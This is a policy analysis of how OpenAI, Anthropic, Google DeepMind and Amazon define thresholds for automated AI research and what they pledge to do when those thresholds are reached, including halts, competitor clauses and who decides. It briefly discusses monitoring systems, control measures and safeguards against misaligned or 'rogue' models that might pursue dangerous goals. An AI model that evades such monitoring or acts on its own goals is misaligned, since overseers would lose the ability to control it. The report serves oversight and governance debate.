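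Suppose that chips run short and researchers have already found most of the easy improvements to algorithms. Effective scale would now grow only threefold a year without AI tools, but with them it grows ninefold, as it did before the slowdown. AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise be, since growing ninefold means tripling twice. But progress is no faster than before the slowdown, so the threshold has not been crossed.

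Anthropic says the threshold should capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". If the gains from AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere, there could be a strong argument that progress will continue at its present pace rather than accelerate further. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

The overall rate is a reasonable measure because a company can observe how quickly its models are improving, but has to estimate how quickly they would have improved without AI. The overall rate also determines how much time people have to notice and deal with new risks. The disadvantage is that AI could be responsible for much of a company's progress without the company crossing this part of the threshold. As version 3.4 is worded, though, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff would cross the threshold under the other part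 of the definition, even in a slow year.

OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical also uses observed speed, but it requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice the normal rate. If effective scale normally grew ninefold a year at both companies, as in Anthropic's example, a full year at OpenAI's pace would multiply it by 9 to the power 5, or about 59,000. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts generations of models instead of effective scale and requires the faster pace for only several months. Still, a company could cross Anthropic's threshold long before it met OpenAI's indicator.

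### Google DeepMind and Amazon

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two capability levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

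The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, was more specific about acceleration, giving the example of a model that made algorithmic progress three times as fast. In Anthropic's illustration, the same speed-up turns a 9-fold annual increase into an 81-fold one if computing power grows as usual. The later wording, "substantially", gives Google DeepMind more room for judgement.

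Google DeepMind's automation level resembles Anthropic's test of replacing staff, but its cost condition is stricter. AI that could do all the researchers' work at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's.

Amazon's February 2025 framework also names automated AI R&D as a critical capability. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of advanced models that would pose severe risks. Amazon gives no figure for speed or cost.

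### Who decides whether a model has crossed

The table compares the levels of the three leading developers.

| Level | What is measured | Baseline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Effect on the whole research staff, as if each had a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time for several months | For speed, the pace of 2024 | As for High |
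| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Ability to replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubled progress plausibly due to automation | Its own staff, or the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much AI help | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than before because of AI | Historical rates | Internal governance bodies |
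| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do the work of any Google team improving AI at similar cost | Google's own teams | Internal governance bodies |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, approves the descriptions of each risk and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees its decisions. It is less clear who now does the underlying assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

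At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses much of the risk.

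Anthropic must obtain an outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of its report leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review at any time. Anthropic does not have to get an outside review when it decides that a model is below the threshold, unless the trust requests one.

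## Whether the product goal and the risk threshold describe the same system

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its safety framework treats "fully automated AI R&D" as a Critical capability. If the planned researcher would have that capability, meeting the goal means reaching the framework's highest risk level. If it can fall short of Critical, OpenAI could meet the goal and continue under the rules for a lower level.

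On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its first goal, the research intern. Three days earlier, it had published test results for its most capable released model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The result suggests that a company can meet a research goal before it reaches even the lower of its two risk levels, although one test does not establish a model's overall level, and OpenAI did not say which model made it confident that it had an intern. This order is unsurprising because an intern is junior to the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High.

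The 2028 goal is much more demanding, and comparing it with the thresholds is harder because they often measure different things.

### What the definitions measure

OpenAI's 2028 goal describes what a system can do. Several risk thresholds, including OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical threshold and half of Anthropic's definition, instead describe how quickly AI improves. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk from models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress".

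A company could build an automated researcher without doing research much faster. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers builds an AI as good as its best scientist, but the system needs so many chips that the company can run only five copies. Its research would speed up very little. A company could also speed up its research with AIs that nobody would call researchers, such as thousands of agents that only fix bugs. OpenAI thinks better debugging could speed up research dramatically, because bugs waste computing power and delay the testing of ideas.

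The product goal and the risk thresholds also differ on human supervision. OpenAI wants its 2028 system to work under supervision, and the company's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) pairs the goal with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could replace all of its research staff, and Google DeepMind's automation level covers one that could do the work of any of its AI teams. A system that did 95% of the work but relied on people to choose directions and catch its mistakes would meet neither definition.

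A company may supervise a system because the system needs help, or only because the company wants to keep control. The thresholds depend on what a model could do, so supervising work that the model could do equally well alone does not keep it below them. A company could test whether the help is necessary by running similar projects with and without it and comparing the results. In 2026, agents at OpenAI still needed frequent interventions on their longer tasks.

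Companies also describe research agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a person would need. Finishing a long task takes planning and the ability to recover from mistakes, but task length does not measure the speed of discovery. An agent might take six months to complete a project that would also take a person six months. Another agent might manage only tasks that would take a person an hour, such as speeding up the small programs that run on chips, and still make every later training run cheaper.

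The last difference is timing. OpenAI can announce an automated researcher as soon as one works, but its lagging indicator requires a fivefold pace for several months. If OpenAI finished the researcher in March 2028 and the pace jumped at once, the indicator could not be met until about June if "several" means three months, or September if it means six. On the day of the announcement, the model could count as Critical only under the leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent. Anthropic's definition allows earlier action because it includes a doubling of progress that the company expects but has not yet observed.

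### How much automation would speed up progress

If AI speeds up a share *p* of research labour by a factor of *s*, Amdahl's law gives a rough overall labour speedup of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The table uses *s* = 10. Progress may grow more slowly than labour, because experiments need computing power and extra researchers cannot produce more chips. One simple assumption, not based on measurement, is that progress grows with the square root of labour, so that four times the labour only doubles the pace.

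| Share of research labour sped up tenfold | Pace if progress keeps up with labour | Pace if progress grows with the square root of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 3.2 times |

If progress rises in proportion to labour, a company whose agents do half of its work ten times as fast stays just below Anthropic's twofold threshold. At 80% of the work it is well past that threshold, and at 90% it has also passed OpenAI's fivefold threshold. If progress rises only with the square root of labour, 80% is not quite enough for twofold progress, and no share is enough for fivefold. Fivefold progress would need 25 times the labour, and these agents provide at most ten times, even if they do all the work.

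Other estimates put the exponent below the square root's 0.5. Redwood Research guessed that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster, which implies an exponent of about 0.43. Anthropic's own estimate implies a much lower exponent.

The table also leaves out growth in computing power. In Anthropic's illustration, if computing power grows at its usual rate, research on algorithms would have to go nine times as fast for overall progress to be five times as fast. A company that sped up 90% of its research labour tenfold would then fall short of fivefold overall progress, even if its progress in algorithms sped up as much as its research labour did.

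Real figures are hard to put into the formula. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday is not a value for *s*, because it adds up the running time of many agents working at once, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The 26% of AI R&D that Claude leads at Anthropic is not a value for *p* either, because AI also speeds up tasks that people lead.

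### Which levels a successful researcher would reach

Suppose that in March 2028 OpenAI has a system that carries out larger research projects mostly on its own, still needs some human direction, and is cheap enough for the whole research staff to use. The table gives a judgement on each level.

| Level | Would the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly | It would help researchers at least as much as a strong engineering assistant |
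| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Probably not | The goal does not require it to outperform the best human scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | Not at first, and perhaps not later | The pace would have to reach fivefold and stay there for months |
| Anthropic, replacement of staff | No | It would still need people |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | Quite possibly | Speeding up most research labour could be enough |
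| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably | "Substantially" faster progress has no minimum figure |
| Google DeepMind, automation | No | It could not fully automate every team's work |

OpenAI could therefore meet its March 2028 goal without reaching its own Critical level, though a company using the same system might cross the threshold in Anthropic's policy.

The system might not stay below Critical for long. OpenAI would want it to need less direction, cost less and run in more copies, and each change would bring it closer to full automation. OpenAI also wants it to improve the methods used to build later models, so its work would help produce a system that could cross the threshold.

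These judgements apply to the levels of April 2025, and OpenAI plans to revise the framework.

### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay posted online in May 2026, argues that the Critical level triggers too late, that OpenAI certifies itself, and that nobody can measure the threshold.

The essay assumes that the pace of progress jumps straight to five times its earlier rate, rises no further and counts as sustained after six months. It estimates that this would produce roughly three years' worth of progress, though six months at five times the pace is two and a half years' worth. Even that would be a lot of progress in building more capable models before a halt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already raised the same problem in 2025, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He estimated that at least four generations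 of models would probably pass before OpenAI knew it had crossed the threshold, since each new model could help build the next.

The best reply is that the lagging indicator is only a backstop, as someone told Mowshowitz, and that the leading indicator should trigger first. The essay also dismisses the leading indicator, because a model that meets it can already do AI research better than the best humans. OpenAI's bar was lower in its 2023 framework, which treated a model as Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a change that doubled computing efficiency. A model could do that and still be a worse scientist than many people at OpenAI.

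The High level gives some earlier warning. Under the framework, OpenAI needs to have made significant progress by that point on the safeguards for Critical. But High for self-improvement strictly requires only security controls, such as protection against theft of the model. High for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. An automated researcher would work inside the company too, so it is odd that the self-improvement category lacks that requirement.

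In its complaint about self-certification, the essay notes that three outside bodies evaluated the cybersecurity abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two evaluated its biological ones, but none evaluated self-improvement. Similarly, the Astra system card reports that Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking abilities, but its section on self-improvement lists five tests and names no outside evaluator. OpenAI might answer that realistic tests use confidential experiments, as its debugging test does. That is a reason to give outside evaluators controlled access, as Anthropic gave METR. Outside judgement is especially important when a company is deciding whether it must stop building something it wants.

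The objection about measurement is also largely right. OpenAI gives one example of a generation but no method for deciding whether two later models are equally far apart. Under its own framework, OpenAI should track a category only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. The essay cites an estimate by Epoch AI of how fast pretraining becomes more efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and argues that even a fivefold acceleration might fall within the uncertainty. This probably goes too far. The upper end of that interval is only about three times the lower end, so a lasting fivefold change should be visible, although hard to distinguish from a threefold or fourfold one. A company under pressure to continue could therefore plausibly argue that it was still below the threshold.

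Other developers face the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology noted, when it announced a project on governing recursive self-improvement, that there are no agreed signals for when such behaviour should trigger closer monitoring.

### A limit on task length

The May essay proposes replacing the Critical level with a limit on METR's measure of task length, known as the time horizon. Development would halt when the horizon passed two months, and an independent body would make the decision. The essay bases this limit on a rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. It describes the number as somewhat arbitrary and says the important thing is to commit to a concrete limit in advance.

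This would be clearer, since outsiders could run the test and would not have to decide what a generation is. It could also stop a model well before it became superhuman. At the essay's doubling time of 3.5 months, a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 would reach two months of working time, about 330 hours, in about 17 months, around the middle of 2027. OpenAI would then have to halt before finishing its automated researcher. If the two months counted every hour of the day and night, about 1,460 hours, the date would move to early 2028, so the limit would have to specify what counts as a month.

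The test would be expensive. METR needs to know how long tasks take people, and timing three experts on each of ten two-month tasks would take five years of combined working time. The models might be much more capable by the time the results were ready.

A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at inference coding. A model's horizon might average over two months even though the model still fails at a step that delays the whole research process. But a company might also run so many agents on short tasks that its research sped up dramatically while the horizon stayed at a few weeks. A limit on task length would therefore detect a very skilled system in time but could miss a dangerous acceleration.

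The horizon limit might also halt useful products. An agent that can spend the equivalent of two months rewriting a company's payroll software has a long horizon, but it may be no good at AI research. It would be better for a long horizon to trigger an outside examination of what the model does for research than an automatic halt.

A commenter on the essay wanted developers to stop immediately, partly because each new model makes a later pause more restrictive and difficult. Another person agreed that stopping now would be ideal but considered a future limit more politically acceptable.

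### Why a threshold might be high

The strongest defence of a high threshold is that ordinary tools should not trigger a halt. Compilers, code search and faster chips all made AI researchers more productive, and few people think their makers should have stopped. A rule that rarely applies may also be easier to keep. If a company had to halt whenever a tool noticeably helped its staff, it would either give up normal engineering or, more likely, stop taking the rule seriously.

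*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* defends the High level by arguing that models below it "aren't scary in this category". Mowshowitz complained that if OpenAI had compared its researchers with a 2021 baseline instead of a 2024 one, its models would already have been very close to High in April 2025. But agents did little of OpenAI's research at that time, so a threshold that triggered then would have been a poor guide to danger.

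This defence justifies a demanding threshold for High. It is much weaker for Critical, because an automated researcher that doubles a company's pace is no longer an ordinary tool. OpenAI has no level between High (an engineering assistant for every researcher) and Critical (a superhuman scientist or a fivefold speedup in progress), and the system it wants by March 2028 would probably fall between the two.

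Mowshowitz argues that such high thresholds make sense only if a company acts when it thinks it might reach them. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity in August 2026. It concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra and tightened the model's security before it had confirmed whether the model was at that level.

Doing the same for self-improvement would require tests that give early warning, but OpenAI's current tests are small. One gives the model a single chip and five hours to improve a small existing model. Another measures how quickly it can train a small language model, though OpenAI acknowledges that success on this test does not show that the model can design and run training at the largest scale. The 2023 example of an AI that independently finds and validates a way to double computing efficiency would be a better warning sign, because researchers could check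 the result experimentally before the whole company's pace had changed.

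## What companies have promised to do at the threshold

A pause pledge is a company's promise to stop or delay development or deployment under stated conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists halting deployment and halting development as separate commitments. For automated AI research, a promise to halt deployment achieves little unless it also covers the company's own use of the model.

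Pledges also differ in what would make a company stop and what would let it start again. They fall roughly into five kinds:

- Stop outright: OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closest, with a promise to stop competing under certain conditions.
- Stop until safeguards exist: OpenAI promises this at its Critical level, and Anthropic promised it from 2023 until February 2026.
- Stop depending on what rivals do: Anthropic's present commitments to delay are of this kind.
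- Slow down at discretion: Google DeepMind has said that it may put work on hold, and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar statements.
- Publish an assessment: Anthropic promises to explain its decisions in risk reports, whether or not it pauses.

### OpenAI's charter and its rule for Critical models

OpenAI made its most sweeping promise in its 2018 charter, when it was still a nonprofit research organisation. It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing and start helping that project. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for stepping in to help. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development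 could become a race without enough time for safety precautions.

This clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it would not slow the company down if it were leading or level with a rival. OpenAI's leaders would also have to decide that the rival shared the company's values and was likely to succeed soon, which they might be reluctant to do.

OpenAI released a trial version of its first Preparedness Framework in 2023. According to a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. It could therefore keep working on a model with Critical abilities only if safeguards lowered the risk by at least one level.

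In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is in development. Together, these rules amount to a promise to stop until safeguards exist, although the first alone would let OpenAI resume work once it had specified the safeguards, even if nobody had built them. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) similarly reported in July that OpenAI had pledged to pause until it could figure out better control systems.

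OpenAI's promise to stop "further development" could mean that it would stop training the model that crossed the threshold, or that it would stop all work on more capable models. If OpenAI stopped training a superhuman research agent but let its staff use the existing version to design a more capable successor, it would be keeping its promise only on the first reading.

When OpenAI published this rule, it had not yet fully worked out how to respond to Critical models, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but apparently designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity before publishing the new version.

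### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards or pauses depend on what rival developers do. OpenAI's covers the case in which another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. This could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would reduce it less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

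- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

For example, if a rival ran an automated researcher with no monitoring, OpenAI could drop some of the monitoring it had planned for its own system. The third condition would require only that OpenAI keep more monitoring than the rival, which could be very little. The first condition is a more serious limit, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

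The clause does not mention the halt at Critical, but that halt lasts until OpenAI has safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so lowering the standard could end the halt sooner. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to "a built-in escape hatch", which may refer to this possibility.

OpenAI has since made further promises outside the framework. In August 2026, it said it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. Its most exact stopping rule applies to individual activities. If the monitoring system reports that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Only a suspected violation triggers this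 rule, so it would not stop a well-behaved system from automating AI research.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the company's leaders as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also wrote that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Even if read as a promise to stop, the statement would apply only if OpenAI concluded that going ahead meant losing control.

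### How Anthropic's pledge became conditional

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy set out these procedures as AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

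In October 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation. This remained an exception to the general rule, and Anthropic's changelog described the 2024 version as maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

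Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general rule. It separated the measures Anthropic planned to take regardless of what other companies did from its recommendations for the whole industry. The requirement for a strong argument that a model was safe became one of those recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all developers acted but one acting alone might achieve little or even do harm. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could therefore end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic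 acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The post announcing the change gives three further reasons. First, thresholds were more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. For example, the company had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the stronger safeguards. The post cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable cyber attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

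The 2023 policy already called for a pause if the safeguards proved impossible, so their impossibility would not be enough to justify the change. The case for the change therefore depends on the claim that a company pausing on its own could make the world less safe. This is plausible if rivals would continue at the same speed with weaker safeguards. It is less convincing if a pause by a leading company would persuade others to slow down or governments to act. A company that paused could also keep studying its existing models, though they would become less representative of the most advanced AI over time.

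### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Critics charged that Anthropic employees had described the earlier policy as binding, and there is some support for this. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach in an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. A year later, the company's changelog also used the word "commitment". These statements would have given readers little reason to expect that Anthropic would drop the rule before the rule was seriously tested.

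Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it always intended it to be "a living document". The 2023 text allowed changes if the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The pledge therefore bound the company until its board changed it, and both sides can find support in the text. Anthropic also said it could have kept the old structure by making the higher safety levels easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. It chose instead to make the change openly before reaching those levels.

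In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic may consider pausing even when its commitments about competitors do not require it. By version 3.4, the wording had strengthened to "would strongly consider." These changes restore the possibility of a unilateral pause without restoring the obligation.

Anthropic still makes some unilateral promises about automated AI research. It plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and central logs of all critical AI development, which it would use AI to search for signs of trouble. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. None of these measures obliges it to stop. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard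 commitments.

Anthropic's chief executive has also made statements outside the policy. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress but said this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

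More concretely, Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is short and experimental, but it targets the use of AI to build better AI. Unlike Anthropic's formal commitments to delay, it does not depend on what the company knows about its rivals.

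### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in three scenarios involving competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In its recommendations for the industry, this means showing three things:

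- Neither users nor thieves, including those backed by the most capable states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the model.
- Malicious insiders cannot use it for this purpose either, even if they have the highest level of access.
- The model itself has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on its own.

Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it has this argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

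To know that this scenario applies, Anthropic would need reliable information about its competitors' unreleased models and would have to predict what those competitors will build soon. Public benchmark scores would not be enough. Uncertainty makes a delay less likely, because the commitment requires clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead.

The online essay *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and a new model whose behaviour it cannot yet make safe. The policy would require Anthropic to hold back the model and leave its successor unfinished until it had solved the problem or used up the lead. In the essay, the company is under heavy financial pressure and tries the cheapest remedies first. It then assigns three copies of an older model to monitor each copy of the new one, which quadruples the running cost.

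The required delay can therefore last no longer than the lead, and may be shorter. If Anthropic considered two weeks too short to be a significant lead, a company with a two-month lead would have to delay for only about six weeks. Lotz reports that Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a year-long delay seems unlikely under this scenario.

The second scenario applies when every competitor that has developed a highly capable model, or soon will, has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it can. The commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about each company's security, monitoring and alignment, including the parts that companies normally keep secret. If four competitors were at the threshold and Anthropic had good evidence about only three, the commitment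 would not apply. Anthropic therefore does not have to wait while a careless rival goes ahead, but one secretive developer anywhere in the world could cancel the obligation.

The third scenario, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", applies if a competitor has introduced a safeguard that reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it for about the same effort or less. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

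OpenAI's new monitoring system could be an example of this scenario. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches. To decide whether the scenario applied, Anthropic would need to know how much misbehaviour the system catches, how this compares with its own monitoring, and whether it could run a similar system with a similar increase in computing power. A detailed technical report might provide this information. Of the three scenarios, this one is the easiest to establish and requires the least.

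These scenarios leave a large gap. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay if it is neither clearly ahead nor confident that all its competitors are careful, which may well be the usual situation in a close race between companies that keep their best models secret. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic asked in June 2026 for a shared mechanism that would let developers slow down or pause together and check that others were doing so. Such a mechanism would help fill the gap by letting each company learn what the others were doing.

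### Google DeepMind's wording

Google DeepMind promises less than OpenAI, which pledged to halt at its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind names a pause as a possible response but doesn't commit to one. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that when the available safeguards might not be sufficient, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until they were.

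In the same version, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's or to confirm the rival's behaviour before loosening them.

In its September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level and explicitly determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Taken seriously, this determination could lead to a pause.

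### Two rivals reach the threshold in the same month

Suppose that, in the same month, OpenAI finds that one of its models has reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement and Anthropic finds that one of its own has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Each company knows about the other's model but not how well the other can secure and control it.

OpenAI would have to halt further development unless it already had safeguards that met a Critical standard. It could not use its competitor clause, because the clause requires rigorous confirmation and OpenAI would only suspect that Anthropic's safeguards are weak. If OpenAI's model were only at the High level, the framework would require security controls but no halt. The model could easily be at that level if AI had doubled the pace of progress at both companies, since Anthropic's threshold for speed is much lower than OpenAI's.

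Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would not be in the lead and would lack strong evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. It would still have to publish its analysis of the risk. If it thought the risk from the whole industry was high, and justified going ahead partly because rivals' AI already posed much of that risk, it promises to also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It could also pause voluntarily.

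If the two companies lacked information about each other, OpenAI would therefore have to maintain its halt, while Anthropic could continue. The table shows how each company's obligations would change if it learned more about the other.

| What the company knows about its rival's safeguards | OpenAI, at Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to judge | Halt until its own safeguards meet a Critical standard | No required delay, but a published analysis |
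| They are strong | The same halt | Delay until its own are at least as good, if all other competitors at the threshold are also strong |
| They are weak | May lower its requirements, under its three conditions | No required delay, but a published analysis |

OpenAI would have a reason to show Anthropic good evidence of its safeguards, because Anthropic might then have to match them before continuing. But if OpenAI confirmed that Anthropic was going ahead with weaker safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements to a level still above Anthropic's. Anthropic would not have to delay in response.

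If Google DeepMind also reached the threshold that month, its February 2025 wording would let it pause or choose another response. Anthropic would have no duty to wait as long as it lacked strong evidence about Google DeepMind's safeguards, even if OpenAI had shown that its own safeguards were excellent.

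## Whether a firm can credibly promise to stop at its own goal

A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect a company to keep, because breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it. Sceptics argue that pause pledges on automated AI research do not meet this standard. Their argument has four premises:

1. The company is trying to build the capability that its pledge names.
2. Reaching that capability triggers the pledge.
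3. By then, continuing is worth more to the company than ever before.
4. No outside party will punish the company if it continues.

If all four are true, the pledge gives little reason to expect the firm to stop. Executives may sincerely intend to stop in 2028 and then find that nearly every practical reason favours going on. But the argument leaves out one reason to stop, which is that executives may fear what the system will do.

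### Conditional goals

A company can want a capability only on certain conditions. A drug maker may work on a compound for ten years and still abandon it when a trial shows that it damages the liver, so heavy spending on a project doesn't show that a company is unwilling to stop. An AI company could likewise want an automated researcher only if it is safe. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes OpenAI's aim in roughly this way, writing that the core challenge is not "getting there" but doing so while people remain part of the process and keep control of the future.

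The comparison with drug makers shows that a company can sincerely hold both the goal and the condition, but it is much weaker evidence of what an AI company will do. A regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale, and the maker cannot overrule it. The maker must also state before the main trial what it will measure and what result will count as success. OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and neither has said what test result would show that an automated researcher is safe.

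A drug maker also often gives up less by stopping, since many of the compounds it drops don't work. An AI researcher that failed its safety tests might still be excellent at research. It would be more like a drug that cures the disease but sometimes kills the patient, in a country with no drug regulator. A dangerous compound also does no harm in a freezer, while an AI company could get both the benefit and the danger of an automated researcher without ever selling it.

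Companies choose their own research goals. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with additional focus, but gives this lower priority because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes a different goal, co-improvement, in which developers train AI specifically to do research with people, from coming up with ideas to running experiments. A company could achieve this without building a system that replaces its researchers, so success would not by itself trigger a pledge to pause at full automation. It could still trigger a pledge to pause when research reaches a certain speed, because Weston and Foerster also want AI research to accelerate.

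### Declaring that a model has reached the threshold

A pledge to pause takes effect only when someone at the company declares that a model has reached the capability, which strengthens the sceptical argument. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw that its earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that risk assessment at Anthropic had seemed subject to "distortive pressure".

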